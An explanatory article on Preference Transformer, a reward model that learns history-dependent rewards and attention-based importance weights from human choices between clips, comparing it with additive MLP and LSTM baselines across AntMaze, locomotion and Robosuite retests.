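# Preference Transformer: reward models of human preferences that depend on history

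## The standard view: people add up a score for each moment

Preference Transformer is a reward model, a neural network that learns to score each moment of an agent's behaviour from people's choices between short clips of it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most earlier researchers had assumed that a person scores each moment of a clip on its own, adds up the scores and tends to choose the clip with the higher total. Preference Transformer lets the score for a moment depend on what came before it and some moments count for more than others. How much this helps depends on how well the plain sum already works.

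The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a_t$ (forces on those joints). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

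The standard theory also requires the Markov property. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, a single photograph of a ball in flight does not show which way the ball is moving, so the state must include the ball's velocity as well as its position. Similarly, a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action.

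For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the reward from people's choices between segments, which are short clips of behaviour recorded as sequences of states and actions. It then trains an agent to maximise that reward. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version with deep neural networks, and its examples of tasks that are hard to specify were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

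Their system ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised using the current estimate of the reward. A program picked pairs of segments from that practice and showed them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The reward network trained on all the choices people had made so far. An average comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the results were good on some games, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

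### From choices to rewards

A choice between two clips contains no numbers, so the method needs a formula that links choices to rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option wins. The score of a segment is the sum of its estimated rewards, $S = \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$. For segments A and B,

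$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}.$$

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely the stronger one is to win.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

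where the outer sum runs over all comparisons, and $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose each segment has three steps. The network currently gives A's steps the rewards 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and B's steps 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction that raises B's total and lowers A's.

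Because the total is a plain sum, that correction pushes equally on the rewards of all three steps of B, including any that had nothing to do with the choice. Working out which steps caused a choice is called credit assignment, and the additive model can do it only across many comparisons. If falls keep appearing in the segments that people reject, the network learns a low reward for falling. Ordinary walking appears in both chosen and rejected segments, so its reward ends up somewhere in the middle. But Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

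Once the network has learned a reward, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. Most of the experiments on Preference Transformer use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The algorithm can then overestimate the value of actions that never occur in the recordings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents an algorithm, IQL, that avoids this problem by never evaluating such actions. For each state, IQL estimates how good the best recorded actions are, using an average that gives more weight to high values. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than that estimate.

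### Two assumptions in one sum

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the summed reward of a segment its partial return, and find that nearly all recent work assumes people's choices depend only on this sum. They propose regret instead, a measure of how far the actions fall short of the best available. Their list includes work on language models, but there a reward model usually scores a whole response at once. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss this framing as a bandit problem, meaning one with a single choice per attempt. With one score per response there is nothing to add up, so the additive assumption matters only if a developer wants to divide that score among the words.

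For agents that act over many steps, the additive model assumes that each reward is Markovian and that all steps count equally towards the total. Kim and colleagues state these assumptions separately, and a researcher can drop either one and keep the other.

The second assumption, that every step counts equally, restricts the model only when a step's weight depends on something besides its own state and action, such as its position in the clip or what happens in other steps. If the weight depended only on the step's own state and action, the network could multiply it into the reward. For example, a crash can still dominate a judgement, because the network can give it a reward of −10 and every ordinary step a reward close to zero.

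Assuming that people judge by summed rewards is also practical, because the agent will later maximise that same quantity. Christiano and colleagues did treat the assumption as a simplification, however. For Atari, they let the reward depend on the last four observations, and they noted that a recurrent network could model a reward that depends on the whole sequence. They also pointed out that summing without discounting means assuming that the person is indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

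### A key and a treasure

That indifference can make the model fail completely. Imagine four squares in a ring: a gate, a key, a bridge and a treasure. The agent always steps clockwise, and the treasure has value only if the agent already has the key. Segment A starts at the gate and passes the key, the bridge and then the treasure. Segment B starts at the bridge, reaches the treasure without the key, then passes the gate and the key. Anyone who knows the rules prefers A.

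Both segments contain the same four states with the same four actions, in a different order. Whatever Markovian reward the network learns, both totals are sums of the same four numbers, so their difference is zero and the predicted probability is exactly 50%. More comparisons or a larger network would not change this. The loss on this pair stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69, even if a thousand people all choose A.

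Early, Bewley and colleagues built a task of this kind in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). In their Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 time steps. It earns 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone after visiting a key zone, and 0 for every other step. The state holds only the agent's position, so it doesn't record whether the agent has visited the key zone.

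Their remedy is to let the reward depend on a hidden state $h$, a running summary of what has happened so far:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the value of the whole path, $R$ is the reward and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the summary. In the Key task, $h$ starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. On the ring, with the treasure worth 1, the rewards of segment A become 0, 0, 0, 1 and those of segment B are all 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, or more than 99% if the treasure is worth 5. Early and colleagues also allow the hidden state to stand for something in the viewer, such as a mood that earlier events have changed.

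The model isn't given a rule for what to remember, so it has to learn $\delta$ as well as $R$. Early and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a small set of numbers forward as its memory. At each step the network updates this memory from the current state and action, and a second network turns the result into a reward. A memory of two numbers was enough for their tasks.

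On the Key task, a network without memory predicted a path's total value with a squared error of 7.764, compared with 0.360 to 0.488 for three LSTM designs. Its predictions were typically off by about 2.8 points, while the LSTMs' were off by 0.6 to 0.7. However, the researchers designed the task so that a Markovian reward would fail, and the training labels were exact totals calculated by a program, which carry far more information than a person's choice between two clips. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an LSTM can recover a dependence on history, but it provides no evidence about how often people's judgements have one.

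The LSTM reward model drops only the first assumption. Its rewards depend on history, but it still adds them up with equal weights. Kim and colleagues later adapted it to people's choices by putting that total into the Bradley–Terry formula. Their two baselines for Preference Transformer were this adapted model and the MLP reward model, a small feed-forward network with a Markovian reward.

### The case for keeping the sum

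A defender of the additive model can answer that the state in the key example is missing information. If one bit is added to record whether the agent has the key, a Markovian reward can value the treasure only when the agent has the key, and the ordinary sum ranks A above B. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. That reward depends on history only because the state does not record the outstanding request.

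*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) observes that including enough of the past in the state can make any history-dependent reward Markovian, but that designing such a state by hand is often difficult. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) adds that the larger state space makes many solution methods less effective. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024. Researchers also ask people for preferences because they cannot write down what matters, yet to expand the state they must know which parts of the past matter before they ask. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that when the state is fixed, some tasks have no Markovian reward that expresses them, and gives efficient methods for finding one where it exists.

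A stronger argument for the sum comes from the algorithms that use the reward. IQL estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which makes sense only if each state has one value. Without the extra bit, the square before the treasure has a high value for an agent with the key and a much lower value for one without it. A better reward model does not solve this, because the agent also has to know what the reward depends on. Early and colleagues dealt with it by passing the LSTM's memory to the agent as part of its state. Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden state did poorly. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the usual form of IQL, in which the policy and the value estimates depend only on the current state and action, so the objection applies to Preference Transformer as well.

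The last argument is that a Markovian reward can probably be learned from fewer labels. With ten possible states, it has ten values to learn, while a reward that may depend on every five-step history of those states has 100,000. Neural networks generalise and do not learn such tables entry by entry, but a more flexible model still has more ways to fit a few hundred choices without capturing the reasons behind them. Kim and colleagues hypothesise instead that preference-based learning has needed so much human feedback because the two assumptions are wrong, and that a model closer to how people judge would learn from less.

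## The Preference Transformer view: history matters and some moments count more

Kim and colleagues doubt that every step should be scored on its own, because people watch a clip from start to finish, and what they see early on can change how they rate what comes later. They also doubt that every step should get the same weight, because people are sensitive to striking moments. To support this, they cite *Evaluation by Moments* (2000), a chapter by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and a study that tracked the eyes of people playing video games. The players took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

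Kahneman's evidence comes mostly from pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, to a temperature most still found unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Averaging the discomfort of the worst and last moments predicts this choice, whereas summing the discomfort over the whole trial predicts the opposite, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

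Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to judging clips, because people rated somebody else's experience. They saw discomfort scores at five-minute intervals and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The totals are 19 and 15, so adding up the scores gives the opposite ranking. The average of the highest and last scores agrees with people's judgments, at 6 for the first series and 8 for the second.

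This is good evidence that people don't judge painful episodes by adding up moments, but weaker evidence about how they judge clips of robots. Much of the effect came from people ignoring how long an episode lasted, and the clips in Kim and colleagues' experiments are all the same length. The uneven weighting of moments might still carry over to those clips. The additive model cannot represent a peak-and-end rule, because whether a moment is the worst one depends on the other moments in the clip.

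### The new score

Kim and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula and change the score that goes into it. For a segment of $H$ steps,

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \hat r(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t), \qquad w_t = w(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)_t.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is a history-dependent reward, and the importance weight $w_t$ is how much step $t$ counts toward the score. The reward for a step depends only on that step and earlier ones, while the weight depends on the whole segment. Suppose a robot stumbles halfway through a clip. The reward for the stumble is the same whether the robot then recovers or falls, but the weight can be larger if it falls.

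The LSTM reward model makes rewards depend on history but doesn't give some moments more weight than others. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps rewards Markovian and multiplies each one by a weight derived from expert behaviour.

### A segment's path through the network

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence using attention. For each position, it calculates how relevant the other positions are and averages their contents, weighted by relevance. Preference Transformer uses attention in two stages, first to summarise the history and then to produce the score.

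A segment of 100 steps contains 100 states and 100 actions. The network turns each into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and adds a second learned list that marks the time step. The state and action from the same step share a marker.

The 200 embeddings then enter a causal transformer, the design that GPT language models use. "Causal" means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For each step, the transformer outputs one vector $x_t$ that summarises the segment up to that point.

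The second stage, the preference attention layer, uses linear maps to compute three things from each $x_t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. In most transformers the value is a vector, but here it is a single number, and this number is the reward $\hat r_t$. The layer compares the query from each step $i$ with the key from each step $t$ by taking their inner product. The softmax function then turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1:

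$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}}.$$

This layer is not causal, so a query can also draw on later steps. Its output for step $i$ is $z_i = \sum_t a_{it}\hat r_t$, and the segment's score is the average of these outputs:

$$S = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}.$$

The importance weight of a step is therefore the average attention that it receives. The following made-up shares for a segment of three steps show the calculation:

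| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query from step 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Query from step 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Query from step 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average (the weight) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the rewards are 0, 0 and 3, the score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

### Training

The network learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices, without labels for either, using the same cross-entropy loss as the additive model. When training raises or lowers a segment's score, it corrects each reward in proportion to its weight, so in this example step 3 receives eight times as much correction as step 1.

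Training also changes the attention weights. A small increase in $\langle q_i, k_t\rangle$ changes the output $z_i$ at the rate $a_{it}(\hat r_t - z_i)$, which is positive when the reward at step $t$ is above the current average. Training therefore moves attention towards high-reward steps in segments the person chose and towards low-reward steps in segments the person rejected.

Kim and colleagues kept the network small for speed, though they say more layers and more updates can improve the results. The causal transformer has one layer with four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), and the preference attention layer has one head. They trained the network for 10,000 updates in batches of 256, using the AdamW optimiser. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first 500 updates and then gradually fell. Weight decay was 0.0001, and dropout, which randomly switches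 off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, was 0.1. On AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot finds its way through a maze, learning the reward from 1,000 comparisons took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Training the agent with IQL took about an hour.

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) objects that a transformer makes the reward model more complex and ties credit assignment to one architecture. With training times this short, the dependence on one architecture seems more serious than the added complexity. The weights come out of the attention layer, so a researcher who prefers an MLP reward model has to get them some other way.

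### A weighted average instead of a sum

Each query's shares add up to 1, so the importance weights do too:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} 1 = 1.$$

Preference Transformer therefore scores a segment by a weighted average of its rewards, which always lies between the lowest reward and the highest.

As Kim and colleagues say, their formula generalises the additive model, which it matches when the rewards are Markovian and every weight is 1. However, the network cannot produce those weights. For 100 steps, the closest it can get is 0.01 each, which makes the score the plain sum divided by 100. This is harmless when all segments have the same length, because making the rewards 100 times as large gives exactly the same probabilities as the plain sum. Before training the agent, Kim and colleagues also divide the rewards by the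 gap between the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, so a constant factor cancels out.

The choice between a sum and an average would matter if the segments had different lengths. Two steps with a reward of 1 each have a sum of 2 and an average of 1. Four steps with a reward of 0.8 each have a sum of 3.2 and an average of 0.8. The additive model ranks the longer segment higher, while an equally weighted average ranks the shorter one higher. Kahneman and colleagues suggest an averaging model for people's judgements of pain, so the average might be the better description. But Kim and colleagues used segments of 100 steps, or three seconds, in all their experiments, so their results can't distinguish the two.

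### What reaches the agent

The agent never receives the importance weights. To label a step of the recorded behaviour, Kim and colleagues feed the network the 100 most recent pairs of states and actions, and use the reward for the last pair. A reward can therefore depend on only the last three seconds of history. If a robot picked up a key 200 steps ago, and nothing in the current state records this, the reward model cannot take the key into account. This labelling differs slightly from training, where the reward for the tenth step of a segment depends on only ten pairs, and only the last reward in the segment uses all 100.

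Leaving out the weights can reverse the ranking of two segments. Let segment A be the example above, with rewards (0, 0, 3) and weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Let segment B have rewards (2, 2, 1) and equal weights. A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.67, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 68% of the time. But the unweighted sums are 3 for A and 5 for B. An agent that maximises the sum of its rewards will therefore choose behaviour like B, even though the reward model correctly predicts that people prefer A.

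How often this happens depends on how the network splits a segment's score between rewards and weights. Rewards of (0, 0, 7.2) with equal weights would also give A a score of 2.4. The predicted choice would be the same, but A's plain sum would be 7.2 and the agent would prefer A. A single choice isn't enough to determine which split is right. Other segments help, because the same opening steps must receive the same rewards whatever follows them, but the loss doesn't measure whether the unweighted rewards rank segments as people do.

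One argument for leaving the weights out is that an agent probably shouldn't pursue them if they only describe where a viewer's attention goes. Kahneman and colleagues regarded the choice of the longer cold-water trial as a mistake, and we don't want a robot that does a job badly but ends it well. Early and colleagues add that a dependence on history can come from a bias or from a good reason that the state doesn't record. However, training doesn't ensure that the weights capture attention and the rewards capture what is actually good. A fall may have a large weight because falling is very bad.

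Putting the weights back in is not simple either, because a step's weight depends on where the segment begins and what happens later in it. A step in a long recording therefore has no single weight. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights to future work, suggesting that they could help choose more informative pairs to show people or stabilise the agent's value estimates.

Other researchers have used attention weights in the reward itself. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier method, SECRET, which adds to the agent's reward using a second model's attention weights. Both SECRET and the paper's own method use reward shaping, which changes when rewards arrive but leaves the best policy unchanged. This can speed up learning, but it would not help with segments A and B, where the agent's objective favours the wrong behaviour.

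### A reward with memory and an agent without one

Even with equal weights, the reward would still depend on history, while IQL assumes a Markovian reward. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call this combination "theoretically inconsistent". Suppose a treasure earns 1 with a key and 0 without it. If the robot had the key in half of the recorded visits, IQL's estimate of the immediate reward settles near 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Hejna and Sadigh's algorithm removes the separate reward model and fits the agent's value estimates directly to people's choices. This removes the inconsistency, but it does so by returning to Markovian rewards and an unweighted sum.

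The inconsistency doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) bounds the expected utility an agent loses when a Markovian reward replaces a utility that depends on the whole path. The loss is at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$ if the squared errors over all paths add up to at most $\eta$.

A small example shows how loose this guarantee can be. An agent can first take a key or leave it, then try a chest or walk past. Doing both has a utility of 1, and every other path has a utility of 0. The closest additive reward gives 0.75 for taking the key and trying the chest, 0.25 for doing only one of them and −0.25 for doing neither. Each of the four paths is off by 0.25, so $\eta$ is 0.25 and the guarantee only limits the loss to 1, the full range of the utility. Yet the additive reward ranks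 the best path first, so an agent that maximises it loses nothing. IQL doesn't calculate this closest reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover Preference Transformer, but the example shows why a memoryless agent can do well with a reward that depends on history.

### Giving the agent some history

Kim and colleagues tested whether an agent with some memory would do better. In an appendix, they gave IQL's policy and value estimates one extra input, the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, Preference Transformer's average fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots hop or walk forwards. Its score dropped on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, a hopping dataset, it rose from 68.96 to 79.84, but the standard deviation across runs was about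 30 points in both conditions. The LSTM reward model's averages also fell, from 24.29 to 19.96 on AntMaze and from 70.98 to 51.92 on locomotion.

Preference Transformer's explanation is that the developers of IQL designed it for Markovian inputs and tuned all its settings on that assumption. This is plausible, especially since both reward models did worse. But the paper reports no run with new settings, so the explanation is untested.

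The choice of tasks may matter more. The benchmark scores agents by its own reward, which depends on things like the distance to the goal or the robot's forward speed. An agent without memory can already earn a top score on such tasks, so the extra input could help little and could still make learning harder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where the agent needs memory.

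One past reward also captures very little history. In the earlier example of a ring with a key and a treasure, every reward before the treasure was 0, so an agent about to reach the treasure would see a previous reward of 0 whether or not it had the key. Adding the previous reward as an input would help only if the model happened to learn a different reward for crossing the bridge with the key.

The LSTM memory that Early and colleagues passed to their agents can keep a record of the key for as long as necessary. With the best of the three LSTM designs, the agents did nearly as well as those that received the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better than them on two of the five tasks. These results aren't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' test, because these agents learned by practising and the tasks were built around hidden information. Still, they suggest that the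 poor results in the appendix don't apply to agents with memory in general.

According to *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an adequate memory must contain enough information to calculate the next memory when combined with the state and the newest events. An LSTM's hidden state meets this requirement by design, but the previous reward does not, because the network also needs earlier states and actions to calculate the next reward.

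Preference Transformer has no equivalent of the LSTM's memory to pass to the agent. Early and colleagues considered transformers an unnatural fit for this problem for that reason. The summary $x_t$ is not enough, because the network computes $x_{t+1}$ from the earlier inputs and not from $x_t$. The agent could take all 100 recent pairs as input, but it would then have to learn from a far larger input. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using a recurrent network to learn a state in which the rewards become Markovian, though in 2023 they knew of no work that had explored this.

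Using past rewards also has a practical drawback, because the agent needs those rewards, or a model that predicts them, for as long as it operates. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point this out for agents with several objectives in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In the main experiments, Preference Transformer is no longer needed once it has labelled the recorded data. If the agent also took past rewards as input, Preference Transformer would have to keep running alongside the robot.

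## Does the model beat a plain sum?

Kim and colleagues tested Preference Transformer on 12 offline datasets. Four use a four-legged robot in AntMaze's medium or large mazes, and four are locomotion tasks with a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker. In the other four, from Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. For each dataset, the researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 random pairs of clips themselves, with ties allowed. They report spending at most ten minutes on each of eight datasets. Four of those had 500 pairs, which would leave about a second to compare two three-second clips, so some of the reported times are probably wrong.

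All three reward models were trained on the same choices. Agents were then trained with IQL, and the whole procedure was repeated eight times. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert), except for Robosuite, where they are success rates in per cent. In the last column, IQL used the benchmark's own reward.

| | MLP | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
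| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

Preference Transformer had the best score of the three learned rewards on 9 of the 12 datasets, but its lead varied widely. On AntMaze it came first on all four datasets and beat the MLP by 29 points on average. On locomotion it beat the MLP by 21 points on average, but 18 of those points came from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where the MLP scored 11.56 and Preference Transformer 84.54. On Robosuite its lead was under two points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs on each of the four datasets.

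Kim and colleagues did not test a transformer with equal weights, so their results can't separate the effect of history from the effect of the importance weights. The LSTM, which has no importance weights, beat the MLP by only four points on AntMaze. This is only weak evidence that the weights account for most of the transformer's gain, because an LSTM and a transformer differ in many other ways.

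### Labels from a program

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the higher total benchmark reward, so its labels follow the additive model exactly. If Preference Transformer did better because it matches how people judge, its lead should mostly disappear.

Without human labels, Preference Transformer's lead over the MLP disappears on locomotion, where they score 80.10 and 79.60. The two are also level on Robosuite, at 77.63 and 77.31. But on AntMaze, Preference Transformer scores 50.00 and the MLP 26.31. That 24-point lead is most of the 29 points it had with human labels, and it can't come from people departing from a plain sum, because people didn't provide these labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model learn a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent more usefully along the way.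 That would be a real advantage, but a separate one from modelling human judgement.

Kim and colleagues also found that the scripted teacher often disagreed with the human labellers. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher chose the segment that ended closer to the goal, although the robot in it had flipped onto its back. The human labeller chose the other. They take this as a sign that people notice context that the scripted teacher misses.

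Labellers on AntMaze were instructed to favour the robot that would reach the goal soonest, and to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. Most of this is visible in the current state, which includes the robot's position, body orientation and velocity. An MLP can learn to give a low reward for being upside down and, if the goal stays in one place, for moving away from it. The program misjudged the flipped robot because the benchmark's reward ignores flipping, and a Markovian reward that took flipping into account would have judged it correctly.

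Some of the other instructions involve history. Labellers were told to mark down a walker that used only one leg, which nobody can tell from a single moment. They were also told to mark down an ant that wandered, but a plain sum can capture much of that preference, since an ant going in circles makes little progress in total. So the AntMaze tasks, where Preference Transformer has its largest lead, don't obviously need a history-dependent reward.

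### Double backflips and blind judging

The double backflip is better evidence that history matters. Kim and colleagues trained the hopper to flip twice in each jump, using 300 human choices in three rounds of 100. Here the agent practised and collected new behaviour between rounds, and the transformer was larger, with three layers and eight attention heads. An agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn the trick. One would expect this if the reward has to track how many turns the robot has made since it left the ground, because the state doesn't record that. But this is only one demonstration, and the paper gives no success rates for either agent. A Markovian reward for spinning fast while high in the air might also produce two turns, so the failure could be partly due to training.

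The researchers also compared the trained AntMaze agents by eye. Over 40 trials, they watched pairs of runs without knowing which reward model had trained which agent, and they preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those of both baselines. However, the judges were the same people who had labelled the training data, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. The result confirms that the labellers thought these agents behaved better, which the AntMaze scores already suggested.

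### What the learned weights look like

Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and importance weights for two segments from a large maze. In the successful segment, the reward rises as the robot nears the goal, and the weight spikes when it turns right towards it. In the failed segment, the robot struggles in a corner and then flips over. The reward stays low and the weight spikes at the flip.

These plots fit the idea that people's judgements depend on a few striking moments, but they are two chosen examples, supplemented by some videos, from a dataset of many segments. The researchers did not ask labellers which moments had decided their choices, or check whether the spikes usually fall on such moments. The low reward for the flipped robot is not evidence of dependence on history, since the MLP could learn to give it a low reward from its orientation.

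### A stronger MLP

Hejna and Sadigh tested a new version of the MLP baseline alongside Inverse Preference Learning. They used Kim and colleagues' labels for the eight locomotion and Robosuite datasets, tuned the training carefully and added data augmentation. Each time the network trained on a pair of 100-step segments, it saw only a random stretch of 64 steps from each, with the original label. This gives the network many variations of a small number of labelled pairs. Hejna and Sadigh consider the technique unsuitable for rewards that depend on history, so the MLP's simplicity gives it an advantage here.

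The average scores in the table are about 83.7 for the new MLP, 79.2 for Preference Transformer and 67.6 for the original MLP. Most of Preference Transformer's original lead in locomotion came from hopper-medium-replay, where the MLP's score rose from 11.56 to 70.20, so that lead was mostly due to a weak baseline.

The new MLP's lead isn't very solid either. Nearly all of it comes from hopper-medium-expert, where the MLP scored 103.0 and Preference Transformer 68.96, with a standard deviation of about 34. On the other seven datasets, the MLP averaged 81.0 and Preference Transformer 80.7. Hejna and Sadigh also tuned the MLP but not Preference Transformer, whose scores they copied from the 2023 paper. It is most reasonable to call the result a tie. Inverse Preference Learning matched Preference Transformer's overall average of 79.2 with less than a tenth as many network parameters.

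They did not test AntMaze, where the original gap was largest.

### New labels from crowdworkers

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on AntMaze, using new labels from about 100 paid crowdworkers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. They showed the crowdworkers worked examples and discarded labels from those who did poorly on pairs that experts had already judged. Their transformer used a modified version of Kim and colleagues' code, and their MLP was an ensemble of three networks with bounded outputs.

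They trained agents with three offline algorithms, three runs each. Besides IQL, they used CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings, and TD3BC, which adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. They also added a third group of tasks, Adroit, in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The average scores with crowdsourced labels were:

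| | AntMaze, MLP | AntMaze, transformer | Locomotion, MLP | Locomotion, transformer | Adroit, MLP | Adroit, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 55.94 | 56.12 | 73.29 | 69.09 | 49.33 | 54.08 |
| CQL | 37.06 | 50.14 | 50.14 | 55.65 | 40.20 | 42.22 |
| TD3BC | 23.75 | 25.43 | 51.86 | 71.76 | 1.83 | 5.62 |

With IQL, the algorithm from the 2023 paper, the AntMaze gap disappears. Yuan and colleagues' average covers six datasets, but the result also holds on the four that Kim and colleagues used, where the MLP averages 51.7 and the transformer 51.1. The gap closed because the MLP's score rose from the original 20.16, while the transformer's stayed close to the original 49.35.

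Better human labels can't be the whole reason, because Yuan and colleagues' MLP also scored higher with labels from the scripted teacher. It averaged 57.5 on the same four datasets, compared with 26.31 in the 2023 paper. The ensemble, the IQL code or the number of labels, for example, may have helped. Whatever the reason, an MLP can do about as well as a transformer on these mazes.

Results on individual datasets can also vary widely. On hopper-medium-replay with IQL, the MLP scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.65, roughly the reverse of the 2023 result, so neither number is strong evidence on its own.

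Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially on tasks with sparse rewards. They suggest that this is because it captures key events in a way that is closer to human judgement. The table supports the claim about averages, since the transformer leads in eight of the nine comparisons.

Their scripted labels allow a rough check of the explanation. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task group, the transformer leads the MLP by about five points on average with crowdsourced labels, and the two are level with scripted ones. This fits the view that people's judgements depart from a plain sum, and is probably the best evidence for it in any of the retests. But much of the difference comes from TD3BC on locomotion, where the transformer is 20 points ahead with crowdsourced labels and 11 behind with scripted ones. On AntMaze with CQL,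 its lead is slightly larger with scripted labels. Another possible explanation is that crowdworkers make mistakes, which may affect the transformer less than the MLP.

### When the wrong reward works

All these experiments except the Robosuite ones and the backflips used D4RL, where a good score doesn't always require a good reward. Typical offline algorithms can produce good policies there even when every reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, citing work by Li and colleagues and by Shin and colleagues.

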